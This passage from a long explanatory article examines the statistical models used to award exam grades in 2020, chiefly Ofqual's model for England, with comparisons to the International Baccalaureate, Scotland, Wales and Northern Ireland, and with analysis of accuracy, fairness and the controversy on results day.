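$$S'_k = w f_k + (1 - w)\,S_k, \qquad w = \frac{15 - H}{10}$$

where $f_k$ is the share of the class with a CAG of grade $k$ or better, $w$ is the weight given to the CAGs, and $S'_k$ is the new share.

The upper limit of 15 applies to $H$, not to class size. An A level subject with the same number of students every year has three times as many past students as current ones, so $H$ is one and a half times the class size. A steady class of ten therefore has an $H$ of 15, and its CAGs counted for nothing. A steady class got CAGs alone only if it had three students or fewer.

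With eight students this year and 24 in the past, $H$ is 12 and the CAGs have a weight of 0.3. Suppose teachers gave six of the eight (75%) a B or better, and the model predicted 50%. The mixture is 57.5%, or 4.6 students, so five students get a B or better instead of four. The boards still used the rank order to decide which five. Within this range, teachers' grades improved the class's results, but a student couldn't count on getting their own CAG.

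Ofqual tried three pairs of limits on 2019 data, assuming that teachers would move 30% of students at each grade up one grade. Limits of 1 and 10 raised the national share of A level grades at A or above by 0.43 percentage points, 5 and 15 by 0.89, and 10 and 20 by 1.51. Ofqual chose 5 and 15 as a compromise between relying on weak statistics and accepting more inflation. In 2019, about 18.5% of A level students were in groups with an $H$ of 15 or less, and another 2% were at centres with no past results in the subject. In English and maths GCSE, the first subjects to change to the new grades, both figures were below 1%.

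The rule's reach varied enormously between A level subjects. These are Ofqual's figures for 2020, as percentages of the centres entering students for each subject:

| A level subject | CAGs alone | Mixture | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 8.3 | 20.4 | 71.2 |
| Mathematics | 9.1 | 20.0 | 70.9 |
| English literature | 11.8 | 33.3 | 54.9 |
| Physics | 16.6 | 37.7 | 45.7 |
| French | 51.2 | 39.8 | 9.1 |
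| Music | 68.9 | 27.9 | 3.2 |
| Latin | 72.4 | 25.0 | 2.6 |

Since CAGs tended to be generous, this was bound to raise results in subjects like music and Latin. Ofqual could have offset the increase by tightening the national grade boundaries, but that would have lowered the grades of some students in larger groups, so it let national results rise instead. Students in larger groups still had to compete for university places with those in small groups.

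The assessment researcher Tom Benton had suggested a gentler alternative, weighting the CAGs by $6/(H + 6)$, so that their weight shrinks as groups grow but never reaches zero. Ofqual objected that CAGs would then still noticeably affect fairly large groups. For the class of 20, $H$ is 30 and the weight would have been one sixth. Even if the teachers had expected everyone to pass, the share at E or better would have risen only from 95% to 95.8%, and the last student would still have got a U.

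### Tiered GCSEs and private candidates

Some GCSEs, including maths, the sciences and modern languages, have two tiers with different papers. Higher-tier students can normally get grades 9 to 3, and foundation-tier students 5 to 1. Running the model separately for each tier would have penalised schools for changing how they divided their students. For example, if a school had moved its best foundation students up to the higher tier, the average prior attainment of both tiers would have fallen, and the model would have lowered its predictions for both, even though the students were the same.

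The boards therefore treated each subject as a whole, with one ranking across both tiers. Teachers could only submit CAGs that the student's tier allowed, but the calculated grade could fall outside the tier's range. A foundation student could get a 6, which was not available on foundation papers, and a higher-tier student could get a 2 instead of being ungraded. Ofqual accepted these grades because the alternatives meant reordering students or stopping a school's adjustment partway. It added a correction at the bottom of the scale because, without one, higher-tier students who would normally have failed might have taken the low grades of foundation students.

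Some colleges enter more than 500 students for GCSE English language and maths, many of them resitting, which made it hard to rank students individually. The boards let these colleges rank students with CAGs of 4 to 1 in groups of ten, and gave everyone in a group the best grade the model had assigned to any of them.

Private candidates are students entered for an exam by a centre that did not teach them, such as people studying at home. A centre's past results were little help in predicting their grades. Teachers might also have ranked them low to protect their own students, since a higher rank could mean a better grade. The boards therefore left private candidates out while grading everyone else, then put them back into the ranking.

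A private candidate ranked between two students with the same grade got that grade. One ranked between the fifth and sixth students in the class of 20, who had an A and a B, got their CAG if it was an A or a B, and otherwise got whichever of those grades was nearer to it. A private candidate at the top of the list got their CAG unless it was lower than the next student's grade. Oddly, this meant that at a school with no A*s in its past results, a private candidate ranked first could get an A* if teachers gave them that CAG, but the school's own best student could not get one with the same CAG.

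Distance-learning colleges have only private candidates, so the exam boards applied the normal model to the colleges of this kind that they had identified. At other centres, head teachers had to be as confident in a private candidate's grade and rank as in those of their own students. Private candidates whom no centre could assess with that confidence got no calculated grade and had to wait for the autumn exams.

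## How the English model was tested, and who warned against it

In April and May 2020 Ofqual and the exam boards compared 11 statistical models by back-testing them, or running each on a past year whose results they already knew. The model they chose got about six A level grades in ten exactly right. Its accuracy in 2020 was probably lower, because the test used rankings of students that were more accurate than any teacher could have produced.

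### The candidates and the choice

Ofqual rejected the simple option of lowering CAGs by the same amount everywhere until the national totals looked right, without testing it. This would have left schools that graded generously with most of their advantage over those that graded cautiously. Ofqual had also ruled out grading each student from their own earlier results. All 11 candidate models predicted a spread of grades for a whole centre, then used the rank order of its students to assign them.

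The models differed in how they predicted the spread. Three were versions of the Direct Centre Performance model, which started from each centre's own past results. Five used regression, which fits a line through past data, to predict every student's mark from their prior attainment, and then reassigned the marks within each centre to match the ranking. Another three estimated each student's chance of reaching each grade and added up the chances. For example, if three students had chances of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 of getting at least a B, the centre could expect two such grades.

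Each model predicted the 2019 results from earlier years' data, with the national results for each subject held at the right level. The main measure was the share of students whose predicted grade exactly matched their real one. In A level biology, this ranged from 66.4% for the best model to 38.0% for the worst.

The three Direct Centre Performance models did well across the four A levels and four GCSEs in this comparison. But in all eight, the version Ofqual chose was 0.1 to 1.7 percentage points less accurate than a modified version that relied less on past results when a centre had few past students. Four of the regression models were also more accurate than Ofqual's version in A level French and religious studies.

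The differences were small, and Ofqual had practical reasons for its choice. The four exam boards had to grade up to 157 qualifications in time for August, and they all had to apply the model in the same way. Some regression models failed to converge, meaning the software never reached a stable solution. The Direct Centre Performance model needed only averages and tables, and it was easier to explain to schools.

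To choose between the standard and modified versions, Ofqual checked whether each version's errors in predicting a centre's results were related to its students' sex, ethnicity, first language, special educational needs or poverty. In GCSE English language, for example, if a centre had 10 percentage points more girls than average but was otherwise typical, the standard version would have predicted its share of grades at 4 or above about 0.8 percentage points too low. The modified version would have predicted it 1.4 points too low. Most effects were about this size or smaller, and they were nearly always smaller for the standard version than for the modified one.

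This was a sensible check for bias in the statistics, but it compared whole centres. It included no teachers' rankings, so it could not detect, for instance, teachers who ranked disabled students too low. Students could also face different risks of a wrong grade even when the average error for each group was small. In A level biology, predictions were less accurate at centres with weaker past results. Ofqual did not regard this as a disadvantage, because the errors were as likely to be too high as too low, but students at these centres were still more likely to get the wrong grade.

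### How often the model was right

The table gives results for the chosen model in a selection of A level subjects, including centres of every size.

| A level subject | Students in the test | Exact grade (%) | Within one grade (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 47,044 | 67.9 | 98.6 |
| Biology | 63,580 | 65.0 | 98.1 |
| Mathematics | 83,898 | 60.6 | 96.1 |
| Physics | 36,025 | 58.5 | 95.5 |
| Further mathematics | 13,473 | 49.9 | 88.6 |
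| French | 7,589 | 49.7 | 91.7 |
| Music | 5,056 | 47.0 | 91.9 |
| German | 2,857 | 42.1 | 87.0 |
| Italian | 799 | 26.7 | 75.0 |

The accuracy of GCSE predictions ranged from 74.5% in English language to 33.7% in dance. Predictions tended to be less accurate in subjects with fewer students, although ancient history, with 681 students, reached 64.3%. Within both A level biology and GCSE English language, predictions were also generally less accurate for centres that entered fewer students.

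Weighting the A level subjects by their number of students gives an overall accuracy of about 61%. Students took 718,276 A levels in 2020, so the same error rate would have meant about 280,000 wrong grades, an average of roughly one for each of the 274,567 students. About 25,000 would have been wrong by two grades or more. Because the model held national results steady, roughly half of the wrong grades, or 140,000, would have been too low. These figures are rough for 2020, when CAGs counted in small groups and teachers' rankings replaced the ones used in the test.

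Some mismatches were unavoidable because the 2019 exam grades themselves contained marking errors. Ofqual noted that the model's range of accuracy was similar to that of ordinary marking, but the two could differ greatly within a subject. Marking gave the definitive grade 96% of the time in one mathematics qualification, while the model was right for 60.6% of students in A level maths and 73.5% in GCSE maths.

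Ofqual's executive summary gave the more reassuring figure that, in 51 of the 55 A levels tested, the model placed more than 90% of students within one grade of their real result. According to a footnote, this excluded centres with fewer than 10 entries in the subject. With those centres included, the number of subjects above 90% falls to 41. The other 14 are further mathematics and 13 languages.

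Ofqual had a reason to leave out small centres, because it planned to rely on CAGs for the smallest groups. But the cut-off didn't match the rule it used in 2020, which still gave the model some influence over steady classes of four to nine students. The exclusion also affected many centres, including 736 of the 2,577 that entered students for A level biology.

Ofqual argued that accuracy within one grade was a useful measure because every form of assessment is somewhat unreliable. That may be reasonable for comparing exam systems, but it is a poor test of grades that decide university places. A student who should have got a B counts as accurately graded with an A, B or C, three of the seven possible results. If everyone in the previous section's made-up class of 20 had received a B, 15 would have been within one grade of the model's result. If an applicant needed and deserved AAA but received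 BBB, all three grades would count as accurate.

### The ranking used in the test

Teachers had not ranked their students in 2019, so Ofqual ranked them by their marks in that year's exams. This gave the model information it could not have in 2020. Whenever it predicted a class's spread of grades correctly, the exam ranking gave every student the right grade. The test therefore measured mistakes in predicting the spread but not mistakes in ranking. The exam marks even reflected luck on the day, which no teacher could have foreseen.

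In 2020, teachers' mistakes in ranking students would add to the model's errors, and a rough calculation suggests the effect could be large. Suppose a class has the national spread of A level grades, and the teacher's ranking has a correlation of 0.8 with exam marks, similar to the correlations in recent studies of teachers' estimates. If both follow a bell curve, fewer than half the students would get the right grade, even if the model predicted the class's spread of grades perfectly. The effect would be smaller in most real classes, which cover a narrower range of grades. Still, the true accuracy of the whole process was probably well below 61%.

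Ofqual wrote that the "only limitation" of using exam marks was that some students had tied. Later in the same chapter, it acknowledged that its accuracy figures assumed centres' rankings were correct, but the executive summary omitted this condition. Without any new data from schools, Ofqual could have added random mistakes to the 2019 rankings and measured how quickly accuracy fell.

It also argued against models that gave CAGs more weight, because there were no comparable past data to test them on. That was true, but there were no comparable data on teachers' rankings either, and the chosen model depended on those rankings for almost every student.

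### The teachers' grades arrive

Schools submitted over 5 million CAGs and rank positions in early June. If the boards had issued the A level grades unchanged, the share of A*s would have risen from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and the share of grades at B or above from 51.1% to 65%. That is about 45,000 extra A*s and 100,000 extra grades at B or above. Ofqual said the increase was far larger than any it had seen in a single year.

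Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how students would do on a "good day". But teachers could have predicted too many high grades even without being generous, because Ofqual had asked for the grade each student was most likely to get. Suppose ten students each have a 60% chance of an A and a 40% chance of a B. A teacher who follows the instructions submits ten As, although only about six students would have got one.

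The figures greatly strengthened the case for adjusting teachers' grades. But they were not evidence for the model Ofqual chose, because any of the models it considered could have lowered the national totals.

### The statisticians' offer

The Royal Statistical Society, the UK's professional body for statisticians, had been raising concerns about the method since the spring. In April it wrote to warn Ofqual about some of the difficulties, according to Civil Service World's *A-Level algorithm row*. It also thought that Ofqual's technical advisory group had too few members from outside government and the exam system, and offered two of its Fellows to join it.

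Ofqual asked the Fellows to sign a confidentiality agreement. The day after A level results came out, the Royal Statistical Society (2020) wrote to the Office for Statistics Regulation that it had accepted the need to keep schools' data and the group's discussions private. But it believed the agreement would have stopped the Fellows from commenting on the choice of model for years afterwards. It also complained that Ofqual had never officially answered its questions.

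Ofqual (2020) rejected both complaints in a letter from its chair, Roger Taylor. He wrote that the agreement protected only confidential information, that members could comment on anything Ofqual had published, and that Ofqual had replied on 3 July. He added that Ofqual hoped to give researchers access to the data so they could see how other approaches would have worked.

The society's president and vice-president, Ashby and Witherspoon (2020), responded that signatories would have been free to discuss the published model, but not unpublished information about how Ofqual had chosen it. They believed the agreement would have barred the Fellows for five years from discussing who had set the limit on grade inflation, or whether that limit was appropriate. The July email came 51 days after their questions and did not address the terms of the agreement.

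Both sides may have described the agreement accurately, since it allowed comment on what Ofqual published and restricted discussion of what it didn't. The delay is harder to defend. By 3 July Ofqual had finished comparing models and schools had submitted their grades, so the Fellows could no longer influence either.

The Royal Statistical Society's statistical concerns were closely related to the weaknesses of the back-test. The society warned that rankings were uncertain, particularly for students in the middle, and that a centre's results could vary from year to year. It repeated these warnings a week before A level results day in its *RSS EPAG statement on grade adjustment in 2020 examinations in the UK* (2020). It also argued there that Ofqual should have collected each student's earlier exam results, coursework and mock exam marks, which might have made individual adjustments possible.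 It suggested that universities consider how to treat applicants whose calculated grades were far from their predicted ones.

Nobody had tested whether the extra data would have produced better grades. Schools set and marked mock exams differently, and Ofqual had already found earlier exam results too weak a guide to individual students' performance. The society agreed that teachers' grades were likely to be too high and that some adjustment could be justified. It also acknowledged that ordinary exams were imperfect and that 2020 grades should not be held to a higher standard than those exams.

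Its case for openness was stronger. The society accepted that Ofqual couldn't publish a finished formula before receiving schools' data. But once schools had submitted their grades, they could no longer adjust them to suit the formula, so Ofqual could have published the options, the evidence and the likely errors for others to examine. The society made a similar argument in evidence to the House of Commons Education Committee on 8 June, and the committee cited it in a report that also called for greater transparency. According to the society, Ofqual had released only a general description, without statistical details, before Scotland published its results in August.

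### Warnings from an exam board and a school leader

According to The Key's *Exam board 'proposed algorithm'*, a notice for school governors, concerns also came later from Cambridge Assessment, which ran the exam board OCR and had proposed the Direct Centre Performance model that Ofqual developed.

Sir Jon Coles, who ran the 87 schools of the United Learning academy trust, raised objections with Ofqual and the Department for Education several times between March and July. Schools Week's *It's too late to do anything* reports his evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry in October 2025, in which he called the policy a "slow motion car crash". He thought officials had started by asking how to avoid grade inflation when they should have asked what would be fairest to young people.

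Coles told the inquiry he had warned Williamson that nobody could accurately model the grades and that trying would be seriously unfair to hundreds of thousands of young people. Coles said Williamson replied that he might be right, "but I think it's too late now to do anything about it". Tes' *Williamson admits ‘many mistakes’ made in DfE Covid response* (2025) reports that Williamson did not recall saying this when he gave evidence a week later.

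Coles was recalling a conversation from five years earlier, but the inquiry has published the letter he sent to Williamson about GCSE and A level grading on 10 July 2020 (*Letter from Jon Coles (United Learning)*, 2025). The number he gave the inquiry was also plausible, given that Ofqual's own test implied about 280,000 wrong grades at A level alone.

In mid-July, the government and Ofqual still had more than four weeks before A level results day. They could have published the error rates or prepared a way for students to challenge grades that were clearly wrong, though it was probably too late to collect new evidence from every school or build another model.

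Williamson told the inquiry that there had been too much "groupthink" across the UK in favour of standardised grades. He also thought people had not understood how unfair the model would be, or on what scale. Yet Ofqual had told his department in March that the approach would probably disadvantage some students unfairly. According to the education website EdCentral, Helen MacNamara, a former deputy cabinet secretary, said in written evidence to the inquiry that the department knew by July that grades would be unfair to pupils whose teaching the pandemic had disrupted. Ofqual published its accuracy figures on 13 August, the day students received their A level results.

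## The models of the International Baccalaureate, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland

The International Baccalaureate published calculated grades in early July 2020, and Scotland did so on 4 August, nine days before England's A level results. They and the exam boards in Wales and Northern Ireland had different evidence from Ofqual's and built different models with it. The IB had marked coursework, and Wales had marks from A level papers that most students had already sat. All of these models still had problems, so comparing them helps to separate the flaws of Ofqual's formula from those that any such formula might have had.

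### The International Baccalaureate

The IB cancelled its exams in March, but it could still grade coursework, which is a substantial part of the Diploma. Schools marked the coursework and submitted it, and IB examiners then marked it again, according to Tes (2020). Teachers also predicted a grade for each student in each subject.

Before releasing the results, the International Baccalaureate (2020) told schools only that the third input would be "historical assessment data", including data on individual schools and subjects. *Awarding May 2020 results further information* (International Baccalaureate, 2020) later gave a fuller description. For each subject and level, the International Baccalaureate had calculated a factor for the school and applied the same factor to every student there. The factor reflected how accurate the school's predictions had been, and whether its students usually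 did better or worse in exams than in coursework.

The organisation described this only in general terms. An anonymous, undated web page, *How M20 IB grades were calculated*, attempts to reconstruct the formula. It isn't an official account, but it fits the official description. On this reading, each student had a scaled mark of roughly

$$M = X \cdot \text{PG} + Y \cdot \text{IA} + Z$$

where PG is the predicted grade as a percentage of 7, IA is the coursework mark as a percentage, and $X$ and $Y$ are weights shared by everyone taking the subject at that level in the same time zone. $Z$ is the school factor.

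Suppose both weights are 0.5, and two students at different schools each have a predicted grade of 6 and a coursework mark of 70%. Before the school factor, both have a mark of 77.9. If one school's factor is +3 and the other's is −6, the students finish nine marks apart despite having the same predicted grade and coursework mark. The adjustment may be right on average for the second school, where teachers have perhaps made generous predictions for years, but it is wrong for a student there whose predicted grade was accurate.

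The IB said in its *IB update on May 2020 Diploma Programme and Career-related Programme results* (2020) that the school factor was "not based on previous cohorts' performance". This was true in a narrow sense, because a school with low past grades didn't automatically get a low factor. But the IB could only tell whether a school's students do worse in exams than in coursework by looking at how earlier students did. Norway's data protection authority later objected to this use of school data.

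*IB 'concession' over grade appeals* (Tes, 2020) reports that average scores rose to a four-year high, but that individual results far below the predictions shocked many students and head teachers. About 700 of the 3,020 schools that received results asked for a review. One criterion for these reviews was whether the school's predictions had been as accurate in 2019 as in 2017 and 2018 (Tes, 2020), so the IB evidently accepted that one unusual year could distort a school's factor.

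The International Baccalaureate told schools that in previous sessions 55% of students had finished at least one grade away from their teacher's prediction, so awarding the predicted grades alone would have had its own problems. In August it instead dropped the school data and based the revised results only on coursework and predicted grades. For some students, depending on what their teachers had predicted, the moderated coursework grade became the final grade. According to Times Higher Education's *International Baccalaureate announces change to awarded results*, the organisation promised that no student's overall points score would fall below its July level. The promise did not extend to grades in individual subjects.

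### Scotland's method

Scotland's education secretary wrote to the SQA on 18 March, asking it to develop a replacement for the exams (Swinney, 2020). The SQA had hoped to mark coursework, but abandoned this plan within days as schools closed, because much of the work was unfinished and moving it around the country seemed unsafe. It also had no earlier national results for pupils taking National 5s, the exams Scottish pupils usually take at about 16. It therefore relied mainly on teachers' estimates.

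Teachers normally estimate grades in nine bands. For 2020 the SQA split these into 19, some only two marks wide, and asked teachers to rank candidates within each band. It also sent each centre its own estimates and results for the previous three years, so that teachers could see whether their estimates had been too generous or too harsh.

This doesn't seem to have restrained them. At Higher, the estimates would have raised the pass rate, the share of grades at A to C, from 74.8% to 88.8%. Scottish estimates had not been particularly generous before. In 2019 teachers estimated that 23.8% of Higher grades would be As, and 28.3% were. In 2020, when the estimates were going to determine the grades, they estimated 39.3%. Teachers may have raised their estimates partly because they had predicted too few As in the past.

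The SQA considered predicting results with a regression on estimates, coursework and earlier grades, but rejected this after at least 40% of the predicted grades were wrong in a trial on five subjects. Ofqual's chosen model had a similar error rate. The SQA's methodology report gives no accuracy figure for the method the SQA eventually used. The SQA could not have tested that method fully, because teachers had never estimated grades in 19 bands before.

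The SQA's method started from the estimates and changed them only where a centre's results looked implausible. For each year from 2016 to 2019, the SQA ranked all centres by the share of their entries in a course that had received a particular grade, and divided the ranking into 20 equal groups. In its example, between 29% and 32% of a centre's students received a B each year, which put the centre between the 9th and 13th groups. The SQA then widened this range by two groups at each end, to between the 7th and 15th, and converted it back into percentages to set the centre's limits for Bs in 2020.

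A computer program looked for the cheapest way to bring each centre within its limits. For one course at one centre, the problem was roughly

$$\min \sum_b n_b\, c(m_b) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_g \le \frac{N_g}{n} \le U_g \ \text{ for every grade } g$$

- $n_b$ is the number of students in fine band $b$, and $m_b$ is the number of grades by which the program moved them.
- $c$ is a cost that rose exponentially with the size of the move, so that two small changes were preferable to one large one.
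- $N_g$ is the number of the centre's $n$ students who ended up with grade $g$.
- $L_g$ and $U_g$ are the centre's lower and upper limits for that grade.

The program also limited each centre's total of A to C grades and the national results in each course. If the national total was still too high, it lowered more grades, starting at the centres whose estimates were furthest above their past results.

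A student's grade could therefore fall because of estimates for other students. In a made-up class of 20, teachers estimate nine As, five Bs, five Cs and one D, but the centre's limits allow six As, five Bs and five Cs. The program must move three students from A to B. That makes eight Bs, so it moves three students from B to C, and then three from C to D. The three students moved to D lose their pass because there were too many As, although the teachers' estimated number of Cs was within the limit.

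The program also moved all the students in a fine band together. If the three lowest A students had shared a band with two others, all five would have dropped to a B. The SQA had asked teachers to rank students within each band, which many found stressful, but it didn't use those rankings to split a band.

When a centre had never offered a course before, the SQA accepted its estimates unchanged because there were no past results to compare them with. The SQA otherwise gave small classes no special treatment, because it reasoned that their past results would vary more, which would automatically give them wider limits.

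### Scotland's results and reversal

On 4 August the SQA left 73.8% of the 511,070 estimates unchanged, lowered 124,564 and raised 9,198. Nearly all the changes were by one grade, but 45,454 of them turned a pass into a D or no award. According to the Scottish Government's *Coronavirus COVID 19 equality impact assessment*, just under 76,000 students had at least one grade lowered.

The public argument centred on deprivation. The SQA (2020) published pass rates at Higher for students from the most and least deprived fifths of postcodes:

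| Higher grades A to C (%) | 2019 results | 2020 estimates | 2020 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most deprived fifth | 65.3 | 85.1 | 69.9 |
| Least deprived fifth | 81.7 | 91.5 | 84.6 |

Moderation cut the pass rate of the most deprived group by 15.2 percentage points and that of the least deprived by 6.9. Nicola Sturgeon, Scotland's first minister, said that a 20-point rise in one year would not have been credible and would have caused an "almighty row", as reported in Tes' *Poorest far more likely to have Higher pass downgraded* (2020). The poorest students' results had still improved on 2019, and by more than those of the richest.

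Both sides' figures were correct. Moderation cut the pass rate by 15.2 percentage points for the most deprived group and 6.9 for the least deprived, but the estimates had also risen about twice as much for the most deprived group. Moderation removed 77% of that group's rise and 70% of the least deprived group's, a much smaller difference. These averages don't show whether the right students lost their grades. A strong student at a school with weak past results could lose an A even while the pass rate for deprived students went up.

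In Tes' *SQA results day 2020* (2020), the statistician Guy Nason made the related criticism that a student's grade could change because of what other students and teachers at the same centre had done, unlike in a national exam.

Sturgeon first told students to rely on appeals, but on 10 August she apologised. She said her government had perhaps thought "too much about the overall system and not enough about the individual pupil" (quoted in TheJournal.ie, 2020). She also acknowledged that the burden had not fallen equally across society. The next day Swinney withdrew every lowered grade and directed the SQA to reissue them based on teachers' judgement alone. According to the Scottish Government's *SQA results*, he now considered the risk of devaluing the qualifications less serious than the risk that young people would lose faith in education.

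### What Priestley's review found

The Scottish Government then asked Mark Priestley, an education professor at the University of Stirling, to find out what had gone wrong. For *Rapid Review of National Qualifications Experience 2020*, Priestley, Shapira and colleagues (2020) interviewed students, teachers and officials and read internal emails. They had six weeks and no access to the SQA's code or data, so part of their account of the statistics is informed guesswork.

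They agreed that the estimates needed moderation, but heard of centres whose final results were lower than in any of the previous four years. This could happen because the SQA had widened each centre's range downwards as well as upwards, and the national limits could then push a centre towards the bottom of its range. Priestley suggested a floor at each centre's past average. He also thought that the SQA had set up its program the wrong way round, penalising large changes to a student's grade when a strict limit would have ruled them out. But strict limits can conflict. If a centre that had never had more than a few As estimated all As, a ban on large changes might have left the program with no solution unless the SQA relaxed the centre's limits.

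The equality assessment came too late to influence the design. A parliamentary committee and the Equality and Human Rights Commission had pointed out in May that it was missing, but Priestley found little evidence of comprehensive work on it until July, after the SQA had finalised the results. The SQA didn't hold data on characteristics such as ethnicity or disability, and believed it had no legal basis to receive them from the government. The government had the data but worried that analysing grades before results day would look like interference. These concerns were understandable, but because of them nobody checked how the method affected these groups before students got their grades. Two days after the results, an official wrote that Swinney wanted "lots of digging in the stats" to show that deprived students had not lost out.

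In May the SQA was still considering whether to discuss surprising estimates with schools, colleges or local authorities, but it dropped the idea once it saw how high the estimates were. "The sledge hammer was because of the estimates", one official told the review. The association of Scotland's education directors accepted that there was no time to consult every school, and offered instead to have all 32 local authorities look at a first draft of the grades where patterns seemed odd. The SQA declined, citing potential unfairness.

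Priestley agreed that talks with individual schools were impossible but thought that talks with local authorities could have caught many errors. This seems right for the worst cases, since one education director said that analysing a whole authority's results had taken an hour and forty minutes. Resolving every case would have been much harder, because the SQA changed grades in 14,050 combinations of centre and course, or about 440 per authority. Some authorities had checked their schools' estimates carefully and others had barely looked at them, so talks might have favoured students in the better-organised areas. This was a reason to limit the talks to extreme cases and perhaps to give every authority the same criteria.

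The SQA told the review that its only regret was that the reversal had prevented appeals from correcting individual errors. It said it did not regret its method, but conceded that the public would not accept such a statistical approach again.

### Wales and Northern Ireland

Wales had kept the older structure of the A level, in which AS units taken in the first year make up 40% of the final mark. Most students due to finish in 2020 had sat these units in 2019. In A level history, for example, about 96% of the 2,000 candidates had a full set of AS marks, although almost a third of those had planned to retake some units.

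WJEC's *Awarding grades for the June 2020 examination series* (2020) explains how the Welsh exam board used AS marks. The board tested Ofqual's model alongside three that used these marks, and found that one based mainly on them was the most accurate, though it published no accuracy figures. In some early tests it added random errors to the rank orders, but its final comparison, like Ofqual's, used a ranking taken from exam marks.

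The chosen model filled in the missing marks for the second-year units, known as A2. For a student $i$ it calculated

$$T_i = a_i + \sum_j \left(m_j + z_i s_j\right)$$

where $a_i$ is the student's AS mark, after an allowance for planned resits, and $z_i$ is the number of standard deviations by which that mark was above or below average. For each missing unit $j$, $m_j$ and $s_j$ are the average and standard deviation of marks in 2017 to 2019. Suppose a student has 190 marks at AS, one standard deviation above average, and two units are missing, with averages of 110 and 105 and standard deviations of 20 and 25. The model fills in 130 for each unit, a total of 450.

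This assumes that students stay exactly as far ahead or behind in their second year as in their first. But the correlation between AS and A2 marks ranged from 0.39 to 0.72 in subjects with more than 500 candidates. AS marks were not obviously better predictors of performance in the missing papers than the GCSE results that Ofqual had judged too weak for grading individuals. The main advantage of AS marks was that they already counted for 40% of the A level.

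WJEC then set national grade boundaries on these totals. It aimed for results slightly better than in 2019 but well below teachers' grades, which would have raised the share of A and A* grades from 26.4% to 39.4%. For centres with AS marks, the model avoided the most criticised feature of the English and Scottish models, the use of earlier students' results at the same school.

WJEC used the totals to work out how many of each grade a centre should get, then gave out those grades in the order of the teachers' ranking, so a student's own total didn't decide their grade. For example, if the totals in a class of two earned it an A and a C, and the teacher ranked the student with the better AS marks second, that student would get the C. WJEC made an exception for some students who were only resitting units and whose existing marks had already earned them a better grade.

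As a result, students who had done well in real exams a year earlier could receive an A level grade below their certified AS grade. The day before the results, Wales's education minister, Kirsty Williams, promised that this would not happen to anyone. The guarantee protected students with good AS grades but did not help those who had improved since. Northern Ireland also used AS results in its A level model. Both governments abandoned their models on 17 August and used teachers' grades instead.

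### Comparing the models

| Model | Evidence on the individual | Use of school history | Openness before results | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Baccalaureate | Marked coursework, predicted grade | A factor for each school and subject | Inputs announced, formula not | Revised without the school data |
| Scotland | Teacher's estimate in 19 bands | Limits on each grade | General outline, with the full method on results day | Lowered grades withdrawn |
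| England | Teacher's ranking, with CAGs in small groups | Main basis of the prediction | General outline, with test results on A level results day | Withdrawn |
| Wales (A level) | AS marks, teacher's ranking | Only for centres without AS marks | Principles, with the full method in August | Withdrawn |
| Northern Ireland (A level) | AS results, teacher's ranking | Not the main evidence at A level | General outline | Withdrawn |

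Wales largely avoided using school history at A level and still withdrew its model, so school history can't be the whole explanation. Having good evidence about individual students wasn't enough either, because Wales used it to set totals for each centre, and a student with strong AS marks couldn't rely on them. Scotland started from teachers' grades and left three quarters of them unchanged, but this didn't protect the SQA, because the students who complained came from the remaining quarter.

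The comparison provides little evidence about openness, because none of the authorities let the public examine a full method and its likely errors well before results came out. The cases are also hard to treat as separate tests because Scotland reversed its decision early. After 11 August, ministers elsewhere in the UK had to explain why their students should accept lower grades than teachers had given them when Scottish students no longer had to. Wales might have kept its model without Scotland's reversal.

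All the models produced official grades that were lower than teachers' grades, with no piece of the student's work to explain the difference. The IB came closest to having such an explanation because, once it dropped the school factor, it could point to coursework that an examiner had marked. This may be why it could revise its results instead of abandoning them. But it had also promised that nobody's total would fall, which would have made almost any formula easier to accept.

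## Results day in England: fairness to groups and to individuals

On 13 August 2020 the exam boards issued 718,276 A level grades in England. They had left 58.7% of teachers' grades unchanged, raised 2.2% and lowered 39.1%, or about 281,000. Of all entries, 35.6% fell by one grade, 3.3% by two and 0.2%, or about 1,400, by three or more. The back-test had implied a similar number of wrong grades, about 280,000, but that is a coincidence, since some lowered grades may have been right and some unchanged ones wrong.

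Ofqual emphasised that 96.4% of grades were the same as the teacher's or one grade away. Most students take three A levels, so the figures per student are less reassuring. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* reported that only 29.9% of students received exactly the grades their teachers had submitted, and about 67% had at least one grade lowered. Ofqual's *Grading gaps in summer 2020* (2021) found that 10% of candidates had calculated grades three or more grades below those they finally received. That gap must be a total across several subjects, since so few single grades fell that far.

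National results still rose, and on those figures alone grading in 2020 looked ordinary, if slightly generous. The share of grades at A or above was 27.6%, up from 25.2% in 2019 but below the 37.7% that teachers had submitted. Among students taking three A levels, 19.5% got AAA or better, compared with 17.9% in 2019 and 19.8% in 2017.

### Rich and poor students

The day after results, the Department for Education confirmed that the model had lowered more grades at C and above for poorer students. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) gives the details, dividing students into three roughly equal groups by an index of child poverty in their neighbourhoods. The table shows how far the model cut the share of entries at each grade or better, compared with teachers' grades, for the most and least deprived groups. The last three columns show the gap between these groups in the 2019 exams, in teachers' grades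 and in the model's grades. All figures are percentage points.

| Grade or better | Cut, most deprived | Cut, least deprived | Gap in 2019 | Gap, teachers' grades | Gap, model's grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 4.2 | 5.9 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| A | 10.4 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 8.4 | 7.3 |
| B | 12.3 | 11.5 | 10.2 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| C | 10.4 | 8.3 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 6.4 |

The model lowered results more for better-off students at A* and A, and more for poorer students at B and below. Critics quoted the figures for C and correctly said that the cut was larger for the most deprived group. But teachers had also raised that group's results further above their 2019 level, by 12.4 percentage points at C or above, compared with 9.0 for the least deprived group. The model removed 84% of the rise for the most deprived group and 93% of the rise for the least deprived. This is the same kind of disagreement as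 the one over deprivation in Scotland.

In September, according to the House of Commons Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020), Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, went further and told MPs that standardised results were better for students from lower socio-economic groups than unstandardised ones. That is true of the gap at A* and A but false at B and C, where teachers' grades would have brought poorer students closer to richer ones than the model did. His colleague Michelle Meadows made a better-supported claim, telling the MPs that results for these groups had changed little from earlier years. The data support this, as all four gaps were slightly smaller than in 2019.

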